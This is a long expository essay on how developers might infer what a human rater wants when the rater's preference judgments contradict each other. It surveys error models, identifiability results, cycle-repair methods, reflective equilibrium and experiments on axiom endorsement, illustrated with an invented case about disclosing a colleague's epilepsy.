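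The comparison shows that the model can reproduce people's divided opinions about an ambiguous case. It doesn't show that either the model or the participants were right, because the person in the grid was fictional. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

### What the rater believes about the reply

A rater's judgment can be reasonable given a false belief about what happened. In an early experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret such feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. In the robot example, the positive feedback would then count as evidence that grasping is good.

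In their model, an evaluator's feedback is a sum over all relevant features. Each term is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present, multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. Developers who know the evaluator's beliefs can solve for the evaluator's values.

This removes the cycle in the colleague case without treating any judgment as a random slip. Let f, s and u be the rater's penalties for a falsehood, a disclosed secret and an unanswered question. Suppose that when DENY appears beside DECLINE, the rater takes the denial to be true. Then:

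- DENY over DECLINE shows only that a true answer is better than no answer, so u > 0.
- TELL over DENY, where the contradiction makes the rater check the facts, shows that f > s.
- DECLINE over TELL shows that s > u.

The penalties are consistent and rank DECLINE first, TELL second and DENY last. The three absolute rules still conflict, so the developers have also assumed that the rater would accept weighing them against one another.

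The calculation works only because the rater noticed the falsehood in at least one comparison. Lang and Forré make the same point with computer code. If evaluators overlook the security flaw in every flawed program they see, their feedback is consistent with either liking or disliking security flaws. Adding one program in which they notice the flaw shows that they dislike flaws, and developers can then apply the inferred dislike to flaws the evaluators missed.

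Developers will rarely know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback still singles out one answer. But a broader model often leaves more ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

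A rater can also understand a reply correctly and still find it too hard to assess. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects changes that an assistant suggests:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(value gain − ρ × g(distance))))

Distance measures how much the suggestion changes, and g converts it into difficulty. The number ρ sets how strongly difficulty counts against a suggestion, and κ sets how decisively the user responds. The user may therefore reject a change because it is bad or because it is hard to evaluate.

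Suppose the assistant has drafted DENY and suggests DECLINE instead. The rater accepts three times in ten, which gives log odds of −0.85. With κ = 1 and a difficulty penalty of 1.5, the value gain is 0.65, so DECLINE is the better reply even though the rater usually rejects it. With no difficulty penalty, the same acceptance rate would imply that DECLINE is worse by 0.85.

To estimate ρ, an assistant sometimes has to make suggestions that the user will probably reject. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the user is as likely to accept as to reject a suggestion at a distance of 2, but the most informative suggestion is at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts only about 17% of the time. In simulations where evaluation took a lot of effort, an assistant that planned this way reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best alternative that looked only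 one step ahead. It had no advantage when evaluation took little effort. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so these results show how a correct error model helps the assistant, but not whether the formula describes real people.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

All these methods start from an assumption about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more observation cannot replace this assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible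 situation.

For example, each row of the table below exactly predicts the invented rater's choice rates of 90% for TELL over DENY, 80% for DECLINE over TELL and 70% for DENY over DECLINE.

| Assumed true ranking | Error rate, TELL or DENY | Error rate, DECLINE or TELL | Error rate, DENY or DECLINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECLINE, TELL, DENY | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| TELL, DENY, DECLINE | 10% | 80% | 30% |
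| DENY, DECLINE, TELL | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| DENY, TELL, DECLINE | 90% | 80% | 30% |

The last ranking is the exact reverse of the first, yet both fit the choice rates equally well.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

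- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a bare description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation probably takes much more, because it has to specify the biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally and call it a conjecture. But they prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens an explanation, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

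The result depends on leaving the planner unspecified. The last row of the table requires a rater who prefers lies to the truth and picks the truth by mistake nine times in ten. Few people would take that seriously, given what they already believe about people, but those beliefs can't be learned from the thirty choices.

### Evidence from outside the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. Developers could write them into the error model or look for other evidence about how the rater reached each judgment.

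Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability that a choice reflects a known bias, such as the error in the Linda problem. The higher the probability, the lower the rationality parameter β assigned to that choice in training. They tested this on questions with known answers, using training data built to favour the biased answer three times in four. The system gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before this training, less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% of the time after training with a variable β.

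The improvement depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. The score rose by more than 80 points where the model's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point where it was below 55%. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they override people only where psychologists have long documented errors. The Linda problem has a right answer, so errors on it are easy to define. In the colleague case, flagging a preference for DENY over DECLINE as biased would amount to choosing one of the three repairs. The judge would need separate evidence that the rater had missed an inference, for example from a betting test of perceived implication.

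**Response times.** In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, then chooses. Stronger preferences make the evidence build up faster. *ResponseRank (2025)* cites theory and experiments that support this link but notes that it is not simple. Suppose two raters both choose DENY over DECLINE 70% of the time, but one takes four times as long on average. Under the model, the slower rater's preference is half as strong and that rater requires more evidence before choosing, which the choices alone could not show.

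*Preference Learning with Response Time (2025)* reports that adding response times reduces the amount of data needed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling (2026)* proves that a system that learns new raters' preferences from examples cannot adapt to all raters using choices alone. Such a system can adapt to all of them if it also has response times and people follow the drift-diffusion model.

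Response times are less useful for finding missed inferences. A rater who doesn't notice that DENY is false has no reason to hesitate and may choose it quickly, which would lead the developers to infer a strong preference for it. Eye movements might help. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. Eye tracking could show whether the rater reread the message about the colleague's epilepsy, but not whether the rater drew the conclusion from it.

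**Asking the rater.** The most direct source is the rater's own view of which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this view is stable, because people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions and people are partly blind to their own biases. Raters may also not remember what they chose. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, 91% of the swaps went undetected. A rater who doesn't notice a swapped answer can't be relied on to explain why they gave the original one. Still, this is the only source that gives the rater a say in which judgment to discount.

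### When the error model is wrong

In the first calculation, the developers assigned the 30% error rate to the choice of DENY over DECLINE. If the difficult comparison was instead DECLINE over TELL, the correct calculation would give the ranking TELL, DENY, DECLINE a probability of 57%. If it was TELL over DENY, the ranking DENY, DECLINE, TELL would have that probability. The belief model is just as sensitive to assumptions about the rater's errors. If the rater understood throughout that DENY was false, but forgot that the epilepsy was a secret when comparing TELL with DENY, the three choices are consistent with a ranking that puts DENY first.

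*Human irrationality (2021)* found in simulations that assuming noisy rationality when the person was irrational in another way harmed the inference of preferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

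Developers can also be wrong about which options a person considered. If they assume that the rater considered all three replies when choosing TELL over DENY, they will wrongly count the choice as evidence that TELL beats DECLINE. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference (2021)* describes, this mistake leads a robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

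How accurate the human model needs to be depends on the kind of error it makes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on the person deviating from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also prove that, for models that meet a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding must never make someone who already prefers it more likely to choose vanilla.

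That guarantee is useful when the error model is nearly right. If the developers assume a 10% error rate and the real rate is 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. If the rater instead gets DENY and DECLINE wrong 70% of the time, the divergence is about 1.03, nearly 500 times as large, and the bound is much weaker. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the human model were correct, so their result doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of how to find that model.

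There may also be no ranking to recover. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that people who must choose between options they consider incomparable may choose differently on different occasions, which can make them look irrational. If the invented rater regards honesty and secrecy as incomparable, every error rate in the tables measures departures from a ranking the rater never had.

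These doubts are a reason to keep the probabilities of all the rankings instead of only the most probable ranking. With the 30% error rate on DENY over DECLINE, DECLINE has a 63% chance of being the rater's favourite, TELL 21% and DENY 16%. Developers who train on the top ranking alone would produce an assistant that almost always declines, even though there is a 37% chance that another reply is best. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI system will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. An assistant that took the 37% chance into account would have a reason to refer the question back to the rater.

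## Replacing judgments with what the rater would endorse on reflection

To correct a rater's errors, developers need a theory of how the rater goes wrong. They could instead start from the judgments alone, work out what those judgments imply, and change as little as possible until no conflicts remain. The goal is the reflective closure of the judgments, which is what the rater would reach by doing this work themselves. Raters seldom have the time, so most methods have a computer do it and assume that the rater would accept the result.

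### Why deriving every consequence fails

The simplest program would add every logical consequence of the rater's judgments to the training data. This works if the judgments are consistent. If they contradict each other, everything follows from them, which logicians call deductive explosion. To see why, read the three rules as descriptions of what the assistant does when the user asks about the colleague:

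1. By J1 and J3, the assistant tells the user about the epilepsy, since that is the only true answer.
2. By J2, it does not tell the user.
3. By step 1, it either tells the user or insults the user, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.
4. By steps 2 and 3, it insults the user.

The same steps also prove that it does not insult the user. The full set of consequences contains every statement and its negation, so developers can learn nothing from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, most of the standard alternatives to classical logic also allow every statement to be derived from a contradiction.

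### Dropping as few rules as possible

One remedy is to reason only from consistent subsets of the judgments. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any of the remaining judgments would make it inconsistent. If the rater accepts J1, J2, J3 and a rule that replies should be polite, there are three maximal consistent subsets, each containing the politeness rule and two of J1, J2 and J3.

The subsets lead to different replies, so developers need a policy for combining them. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses five policies, three of which show the range:

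| Policy | Accepts a conclusion if | Result in the colleague case |
|---|---|---|
| Free | It follows from the judgments that all the subsets share | The reply should be polite |
| Strong | It follows from every subset | The reply should be polite, and should be TELL, DENY or DECLINE |
| Weak | It follows from at least one subset | The reply should disclose the epilepsy, and it should not |

The free and strong policies never lead to a contradiction, but they don't determine which of the three replies to give. Another of the five policies uses only the largest subsets, which doesn't help here because all three are the same size. It would rule out TELL if the rater also accepted the rule "never reveal anyone's medical history", because TELL would then break two rules while DENY and DECLINE still broke one each. But the rater may only have expressed the same concern twice, which seems a poor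 reason to rule out TELL.

Developers can choose between repairs by weighting the judgments. *Penalty logic and its Link with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) gives every judgment a penalty for violating it, with an infinite penalty for a judgment that nothing may override. The best repair has the lowest total penalty. Suppose J1, J2 and J3 have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Reply | Rule dropped | Weight lost | Weight kept |
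|---|---|---|---|
| DECLINE | J3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| TELL | J2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| DENY | J1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Weighted repair drops J3, so the assistant declines. The dropped and kept weights always add up to 2.4, so dropping the least weight is the same as keeping the most. *Cost-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Weighted Knowledge Bases* (2024) proves this equivalence for databases of weighted facts.

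The answer is only as reliable as the weights, which here equal the rater's choice rates in the three comparisons. As noted earlier, those rates don't measure how much the rater cares about each rule. If secrecy had a weight of 0.65, the assistant would disclose the epilepsy.

Adding the weights is a further assumption. As *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* points out, it makes violating two judgments of weight 5 worse than violating one of weight 9. Suppose the assistant can only lie or make a true remark that reveals a secret without answering the question. If the lie violates judgments with a total weight of 0.9 and the remark violates judgments with a total weight of 1.5, weighted repair favours the lie. A rater who puts honesty before everything else would want the remark. Finding the repair that violates the least total weight is also intractable in general, since even checking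 a large set of rules for consistency is hard.

Dropping J3 entirely would be excessive in any case, since the assistant could then refuse to answer harmless questions, such as ones about the weather. The standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, describes how a person should accept a new statement while giving up as little as possible. A person who gives up J3 can keep weaker rules that follow from it, such as "answer every direct question unless the answer would disclose a confidence". If they have to choose which beliefs to give up, they give up the ones they hold least firmly.

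The order of the statements can matter because the theory always accepts the newest one. Suppose the rater knows the facts of the colleague case and holds honesty most firmly, then secrecy, then answering. If the rater adopts J3 last, the rater keeps it and gives up J2, which is held less firmly than J1, and this leads to TELL. If J1 or J2 comes last, the rater gives up J3, which leads to DECLINE. The theory also assumes logical omniscience, an ideal that raters with hidden contradictions don't meet.

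Paraconsistent logics block the explosion, so all three rules can stay. Many of them reject step 4 of the proof, the move from "A or B" and "not A" to B. If A can be both true and false, its falsity doesn't show that B is true. The rater could then accept that the assistant both should and should not disclose the epilepsy, without having to accept that it should insult anyone. This is a reasonable way to store conflicting judgments until someone can examine them, but the assistant still has to reply to the user.

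### Overriding as few comparisons as possible

The same approach works for comparisons. We look for the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the rater's thirty choices, instead of dropping rules.

| Ranking, best first | TELL or DENY | DECLINE or TELL | DENY or DECLINE | Choices overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECLINE, TELL, DENY | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| TELL, DENY, DECLINE | 1 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
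| DENY, DECLINE, TELL | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The other three rankings override 16, 18 and 20 choices. The error model with equal error rates also favoured DECLINE, TELL, DENY, but here the developers need not believe that the seven choices of DENY over DECLINE were errors. They only want to override as few choices as possible.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, built this kind of repair into training, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They first measured how often such judges contradict themselves. On a benchmark where each prompt has four replies, the judges' comparisons contained a cycle for 4.9% of prompts on average. The repair then has four steps:

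1. The judge compares every pair of replies to a prompt.
2. The program draws an arrow from each winner to the reply it beat.
3. It removes the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle.
4. It scores each reply by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

For up to ten replies, the program can find the smallest set by trying every possibility. For more, it uses an approximation.

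Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these scores and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. It scored 52.7, compared with 51.2 for a model trained on the judge's unrepaired win rates. Breaking cycles at random gave 51.6, and reversing arrows instead of removing them gave 51.0. The differences are small, and each figure is the best score from any point in two training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The evaluators were also AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters would endorse the repaired judgments.

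The invented rater's three majorities form a cycle in which each reply has one win and one loss, so all three score zero and training doesn't favour any of them. Removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, so the three smallest repairs are tied. If the program removes the arrow from DENY to DECLINE, then DECLINE scores 1, TELL 0 and DENY −1. Removing another arrow would put a different reply first. After the repair, training therefore favours one reply, and which one depends entirely on how the program breaks ties.

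Ties like this are common. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a LessWrong post by niplav, measures the size of a repair by the number of arrows it adds or removes. In an example with seven options and seven preferences, 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings tie for closest to the original. In random examples, the average number of closest rankings rises from about 4 for three options to about 40 for six. Part of this ambiguity comes from missing comparisons, since the seven preferences in the first example cover only a third of the pairs.

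In later work, niplav proved that finding the closest ranking is NP-hard and that the repair can change preferences that were already consistent with each other. Someone might rank fruits consistently and dairy products consistently but have cycles when comparing fruit with dairy, and the closest overall ranking might reorder the fruits. But if all the options fall into two groups, and the person prefers every option in the first group to every option in the second, the repaired ranking always keeps the first group above the second. For example, if the only options are TELL, DENY, DECLINE and an insult, and the invented rater prefers the first three to the insult, the insult stays last.

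niplav also considers Hodge decomposition, the technique that splits preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part. It is much faster, and it always gives a single set of scores, though some may be equal. For the three majorities it gives a three-way tie. For the rater's log odds, as an earlier calculation showed, it puts TELL 0.09 ahead of DECLINE. So whether the assistant protects the colleague's secret can depend on whether the developers measure change by overridden choices or by log odds.

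### Labels that a language model finds coherent

A more radical method does without the rater's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a language model label a dataset by searching for the labels that fit together best. They called the method internal coherence maximisation, and it gives each complete set of labels a score:

α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − number of inconsistent pairs

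The first part measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can predict each label from the rest. Mutual predictability is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept, such as correctness. The second part penalises contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly chooses an example, gives it the label most likely under the model, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score improves. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape from a poor start, but it does this less often as the search continues.

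Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models. The table shows the models' accuracy after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Trained on the model's own coherent labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label per comparison) |

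They also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant as highly on average as one trained on production-quality human labels. Its scores were higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

These results show that a language model already contains a good approximation of many widely shared concepts, but not that the method can recover what a particular rater thinks. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentioning the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. It would likewise fail to recover a rater's unusual view of when secrecy outweighs honesty.

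The check for contradictions wouldn't detect the invented rater's cycle either. For comparisons, it only rules out labeling both A better than B and B better than A. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency, but if so, it enforces them according to the model's concepts. In one experiment, the method's labels produced better models than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the method's labels better match the model's own understanding of the task.

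*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a general theory of such methods, among which it counts debate. It defines coherence as how likely a model's behaviours are when taken together. According to the theory, favouring coherent behaviour guards against overfitting when there are few human labels, and a pretrained language model is the best available standard of coherence because it comes closest to the process that generated the data. The argument is good when the missing labels have right answers that the training text reflects. But in the colleague case, the text reflects what many people have written about honesty and secrets, and this rater may disagree with them.

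### Reflective equilibrium

All these methods are designed to preserve as many of the judgments as possible. Philosophers have a different model of reflection, in which people also look for principles that explain their judgments. Nelson Goodman proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium and used it to defend a theory of justice.

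People start with their judgments and look for principles that fit them. Where a principle and a judgment disagree, they revise one or the other until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". So the invented rater could start with both the comparisons and the three rules, and revise either.

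Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into a model that a computer can run. The model contains a fixed pool of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences the person accepts, which may contradict each other in ways that are not obvious. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three measures determine how good a combination of theory and commitments is:

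- **Account** is high when the theory implies the commitments and little else.
- **Systematicity** is high when a few principles have many consequences.
- **Faithfulness** is high when the person has given up few of the initial commitments.

In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues combine the measures as follows:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The computer chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The score never falls from one step to the next, so the process always ends.

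In one example, a person accepts four sentences, s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, without noticing that s₂ implies that s₄ is false. Another sentence, s₁, implies s₃, s₄ and s₅. The model adopts s₁ as its only principle. It drops s₂ from the commitments and adds s₁, which the person had never accepted. Weighted repair could not add s₁, because it only removes judgments.

A second example starts with five sentences that don't contradict each other. Principle s₁ explains some of them and principle s₂ explains others just as well, but s₁ and s₂ are incompatible. There are two equally good end states, and which one the person reaches depends on random choices along the way.

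We can extend the colleague case in the same way. Suppose the pool contains J1, J2, J3 and the principle "never betray anyone's trust". Lying betrays the user and disclosure betrays the colleague, so this principle implies J1 and J2. Because it explains two of the three rules, the model drops J3, and the assistant declines. If the principle is instead "be completely open with the user", it implies J1 and J3, so the model drops J2, and the assistant discloses the epilepsy. With both principles in the pool, the two end states are equally good. So whoever writes the list of available principles strongly influences what the rater "would endorse".

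A higher weight on faithfulness in the formula makes the process more conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set that weight. Their model treats all of a person's commitments as equally firm, although they note that weighting commitments by firmness would be straightforward.

*Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) describes a rival model based on how probable the person finds each theory. In that model, anyone in equilibrium accepts a consistent set of claims and everything that follows from it. This deductive closure is harmless because reflection has already removed the contradictions.

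### The answer a person would give without limits

Some philosophers use an even more demanding kind of reflection to define what is good for a person. On these full-information accounts, your good depends on what you would want if you knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them without error. Peter Railton's 1986 version defines it as what this ideal self would want your actual self to want. The difference matters because the two selves have different needs. For example, an ideal self who speaks every language doesn't need a phrase book, but would still advise the actual traveller to pack one.

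Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell define AI alignment similarly in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They imagine pointing out a person's biases, giving the person access to all the knowledge in the world, and letting them think for as long as they like. An aligned system gives the answer the person would give "after these limitations have been removed". They identify this with reflective equilibrium, but doubt that the concept is well defined for real people, partly because of the critique of the inner rational agent.

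This definition requires much more than reflective closure. To reach closure, the rater only has to see what the existing judgments imply and revise those judgments. The ideal rater would also know how often people lose their jobs because their diagnoses leaked, and what users do after a refusal. Such facts could change how much the rater cares about secrecy, even if J1, J2 and J3 had never conflicted.

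Irving and Askell expect disagreement and uncertainty to persist even in reflective equilibrium. They suggest that a system can then usually fall back on inaction, for example by delaying a decision that might be catastrophic. In the colleague case, DECLINE is the reply closest to inaction. It may well be the safest reply, but it breaks J3, so it isn't neutral between the three rules.

### Objections and replies

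**Reflection may have many end points.** In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people can idealise themselves in many ways, that these may lead to different values, and that a person's present attitudes may not determine which way is right. Even the order in which someone meets the arguments could matter. A rater who first reads about a patient who lost a job after a leak may build a view around secrecy and later give up J3. If the same rater first reads about evasive answers that put a patient in danger, they may give up J2 instead.

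Defenders reply that we can compare the end points as scientists compare theories, and Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, suggests using scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence. Brophy adds that having several defensible answers might be good because it leaves room for reasonable disagreement. But the principle of trust and the principle of openness are about equally simple and each explains two of the three rules, so these criteria don't settle which is better.

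Another answer is to rely only on what all the end points share, as in the strong policy for maximal consistent subsets. This is cautious and respects the rater's uncertainty. In the colleague case, the assistant would avoid replies that break two rules at once, but would have no basis for choosing among TELL, DENY and DECLINE.

**The ideal self may be too different from the actual person to have authority over them.** David Velleman, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised versions of this problem against full-information accounts in the 1980s and 1990s. Velleman pointed out that the same facts can move people differently depending on how vividly or in what form they are presented, so "full information" doesn't determine a single set of desires. Sobel doubted that one person could grasp what it is like to live many different lives, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Rosati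 argued that someone who could take in all this information might be so unlike the actual person that the latter has no reason to defer to them.

Railton's version answers part of the objection, because the ideal self's advice takes the actual person's circumstances into account. But it doesn't explain why the rater should trust an adviser with a very different character. The objection has much less force against modest reflection. A rater who spends five minutes comparing J1, J2 and J3 and then changes one of them is still recognisably the same person. Developers therefore have a better claim to speak for the rater when they predict the result of those five minutes than when they predict the views of someone who knows everything.

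**Reflection may only make bad judgments consistent.** Critics of reflective equilibrium, including Richard Brandt and Peter Singer, objected that it gives too much credit to the intuitions people start with. A prejudiced rater can be perfectly consistent, leaving no conflict to prompt a revision. Brophy gives the usual reply, that people should first set aside judgments made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest, and then test the rest against well-supported theories from other fields, such as psychology. This is wide reflective equilibrium, while the narrow kind considers only judgments and principles.

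For the invented rater, the wide method might do better than counting. If there is good evidence that people comparing two replies on a screen often fail to notice that one is false, the rater has a reason to discount the preference for DENY over DECLINE, however often the rater expressed it. But this helps only where such evidence exists, and psychology can't show, for example, that secrecy matters more than answering a question.

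**The most coherent repair need not be the one the rater would choose.** Liu and colleagues tried four ways of wording the instructions to the AI judge. The wording that made it most accurate, at 85.7%, also produced the most cycles, and the wording that produced the fewest cycles made it least accurate, at 76.8%. Four wordings are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a more consistent judge can be less accurate. In a study of human raters by Wen and colleagues, five annotators guessed from pairs of blog posts which author was male. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions, where random guessing would give 50%.

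One reply is that developers can treat a computed repair as a prediction and check it with the rater. That works if reflective equilibrium is valuable because of the state it leads to, since then it doesn't matter who finds that state. Beisbart and colleagues contrast this position with proceduralism, which holds that a person's view is justified only if they have followed the right steps. A proceduralist would not accept a computed repair even if it matched the rater's eventual answer, because the rater hasn't done the reflecting.

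The colleague case gives some support to the proceduralist. Weighted repair, counting overridden choices and the principle of trust all lead to DECLINE, while Hodge decomposition of the log odds and the principle of openness lead to TELL. The rater hasn't endorsed any of these methods. A rater who saw the conflict might also do something that none of them allows for, such as treating medical secrets differently from other secrets.

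### Proposals to build reflection into alignment

Brophy argues that AI companies already do something like reflective equilibrium without calling it that. In constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a written list of principles. In Brophy's comparison, filtered human ratings correspond to considered judgments, the trained model's patterns of behaviour to moral principles, and the written constitution to a background theory. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, supplies difficult cases that test whether these fit together.

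The comparison breaks down, in Brophy's view, where the written principles are fixed. In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment about a case can overturn a principle as well as the reverse. Developers who followed this model would treat the colleague case as a possible reason to rewrite J1, J2 or J3, whereas a fixed list would only allow the model to reinterpret them. Brophy suggests three ways to make the process more flexible:

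- Developers could prompt a model to revisit its value judgments periodically as new cases appear.
- Several models with different moral outlooks could deliberate together.
- Developers could ask a model to report how its reasoning about a type of case has changed, and why.

Brophy calls these ideas preliminary and reports no experiments on them. Brophy also accepts that language models don't hold moral beliefs as people do, so the designers do the actual reflecting. If their reflection settles the colleague case, the result may be well justified, but it isn't the rater's reflective closure.

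Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, says language models can help people reflect by comparing principles, inventing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. Neuman mainly worries that they may also produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". A model asked to resolve the colleague case might recommend a reply that is honest, discreet and as helpful as possible. In practice that reply is DECLINE, which means the rater has given up J3, but the wording hides this by sounding like a solution.

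In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether a rater's reflective judgments exist before the rater reflects. They review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and that making a choice can change what a person values afterwards. The effect is strongest when the original preference was weak or uncertain. A rater who hesitates between secrecy and answering may come to care more about secrecy after picking DECLINE, or less after picking TELL.

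Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as governing how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want preferences to develop coherently, without manipulation, and in ways people endorse on reflection. But a system that helps someone reflect also influences what they will endorse. If an assistant presents the three rules together with a persuasive case for dropping J3, the rater's later approval of DECLINE is weak evidence that the rater would have reached the same view without its help.

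## What people do when shown that their judgments conflict

Every computed repair in the colleague case is a prediction about what the rater would accept. Researchers can test such predictions by showing people their own conflicting judgments and recording each person's reconciliation, meaning which judgment the person chooses to change, if any.

In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden describe how Leonard Savage contradicted his own theory when he first faced the choices between $500,000 and $2,500,000, then convinced himself that he had made an error. But Savage had devised the axioms he was breaking, so his willingness to follow them is weak evidence about anyone else. Later researchers showed ordinary people that their judgments conflicted. They mostly used gambles, because they could then pay participants according to their choices.

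### Letting an axiom choose

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports the best-known of these experiments, which had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. It used gambles that paid between $0 and $30 to test six axioms of consistent choice and, as a control, the reverse of each.

| Axiom | What it requires | Wanted the axiom | Wanted its reverse |
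|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 12% |
| Stochastic dominance | Choose A over B if A gives at least as good a chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose "A or else C" over "B or else C" when the probabilities match | 83% | 14% |
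| Branch independence | If you choose "A or else C" over "B or else C", choose the same way when D replaces C in both | 82% | 15% |
| Consistency | If you choose A over B once, choose A over B every time | 85% | 5% |

The invented rater's cycle violates transitivity. A rater who chooses DENY over DECLINE, but chooses DECLINE from all three replies, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

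In the first stage, participants decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them. Suppose transitivity was the rule used for payment, and a participant chose A over B and B over C. If they had selected the rule, they received A rather than C. Otherwise, they chose between A and C themselves. Participants did not know which gambles a rule would apply to, so selecting a rule they disagreed with could leave them with a gamble they did not want. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider this a demanding test because people generally dislike having choices made for them.

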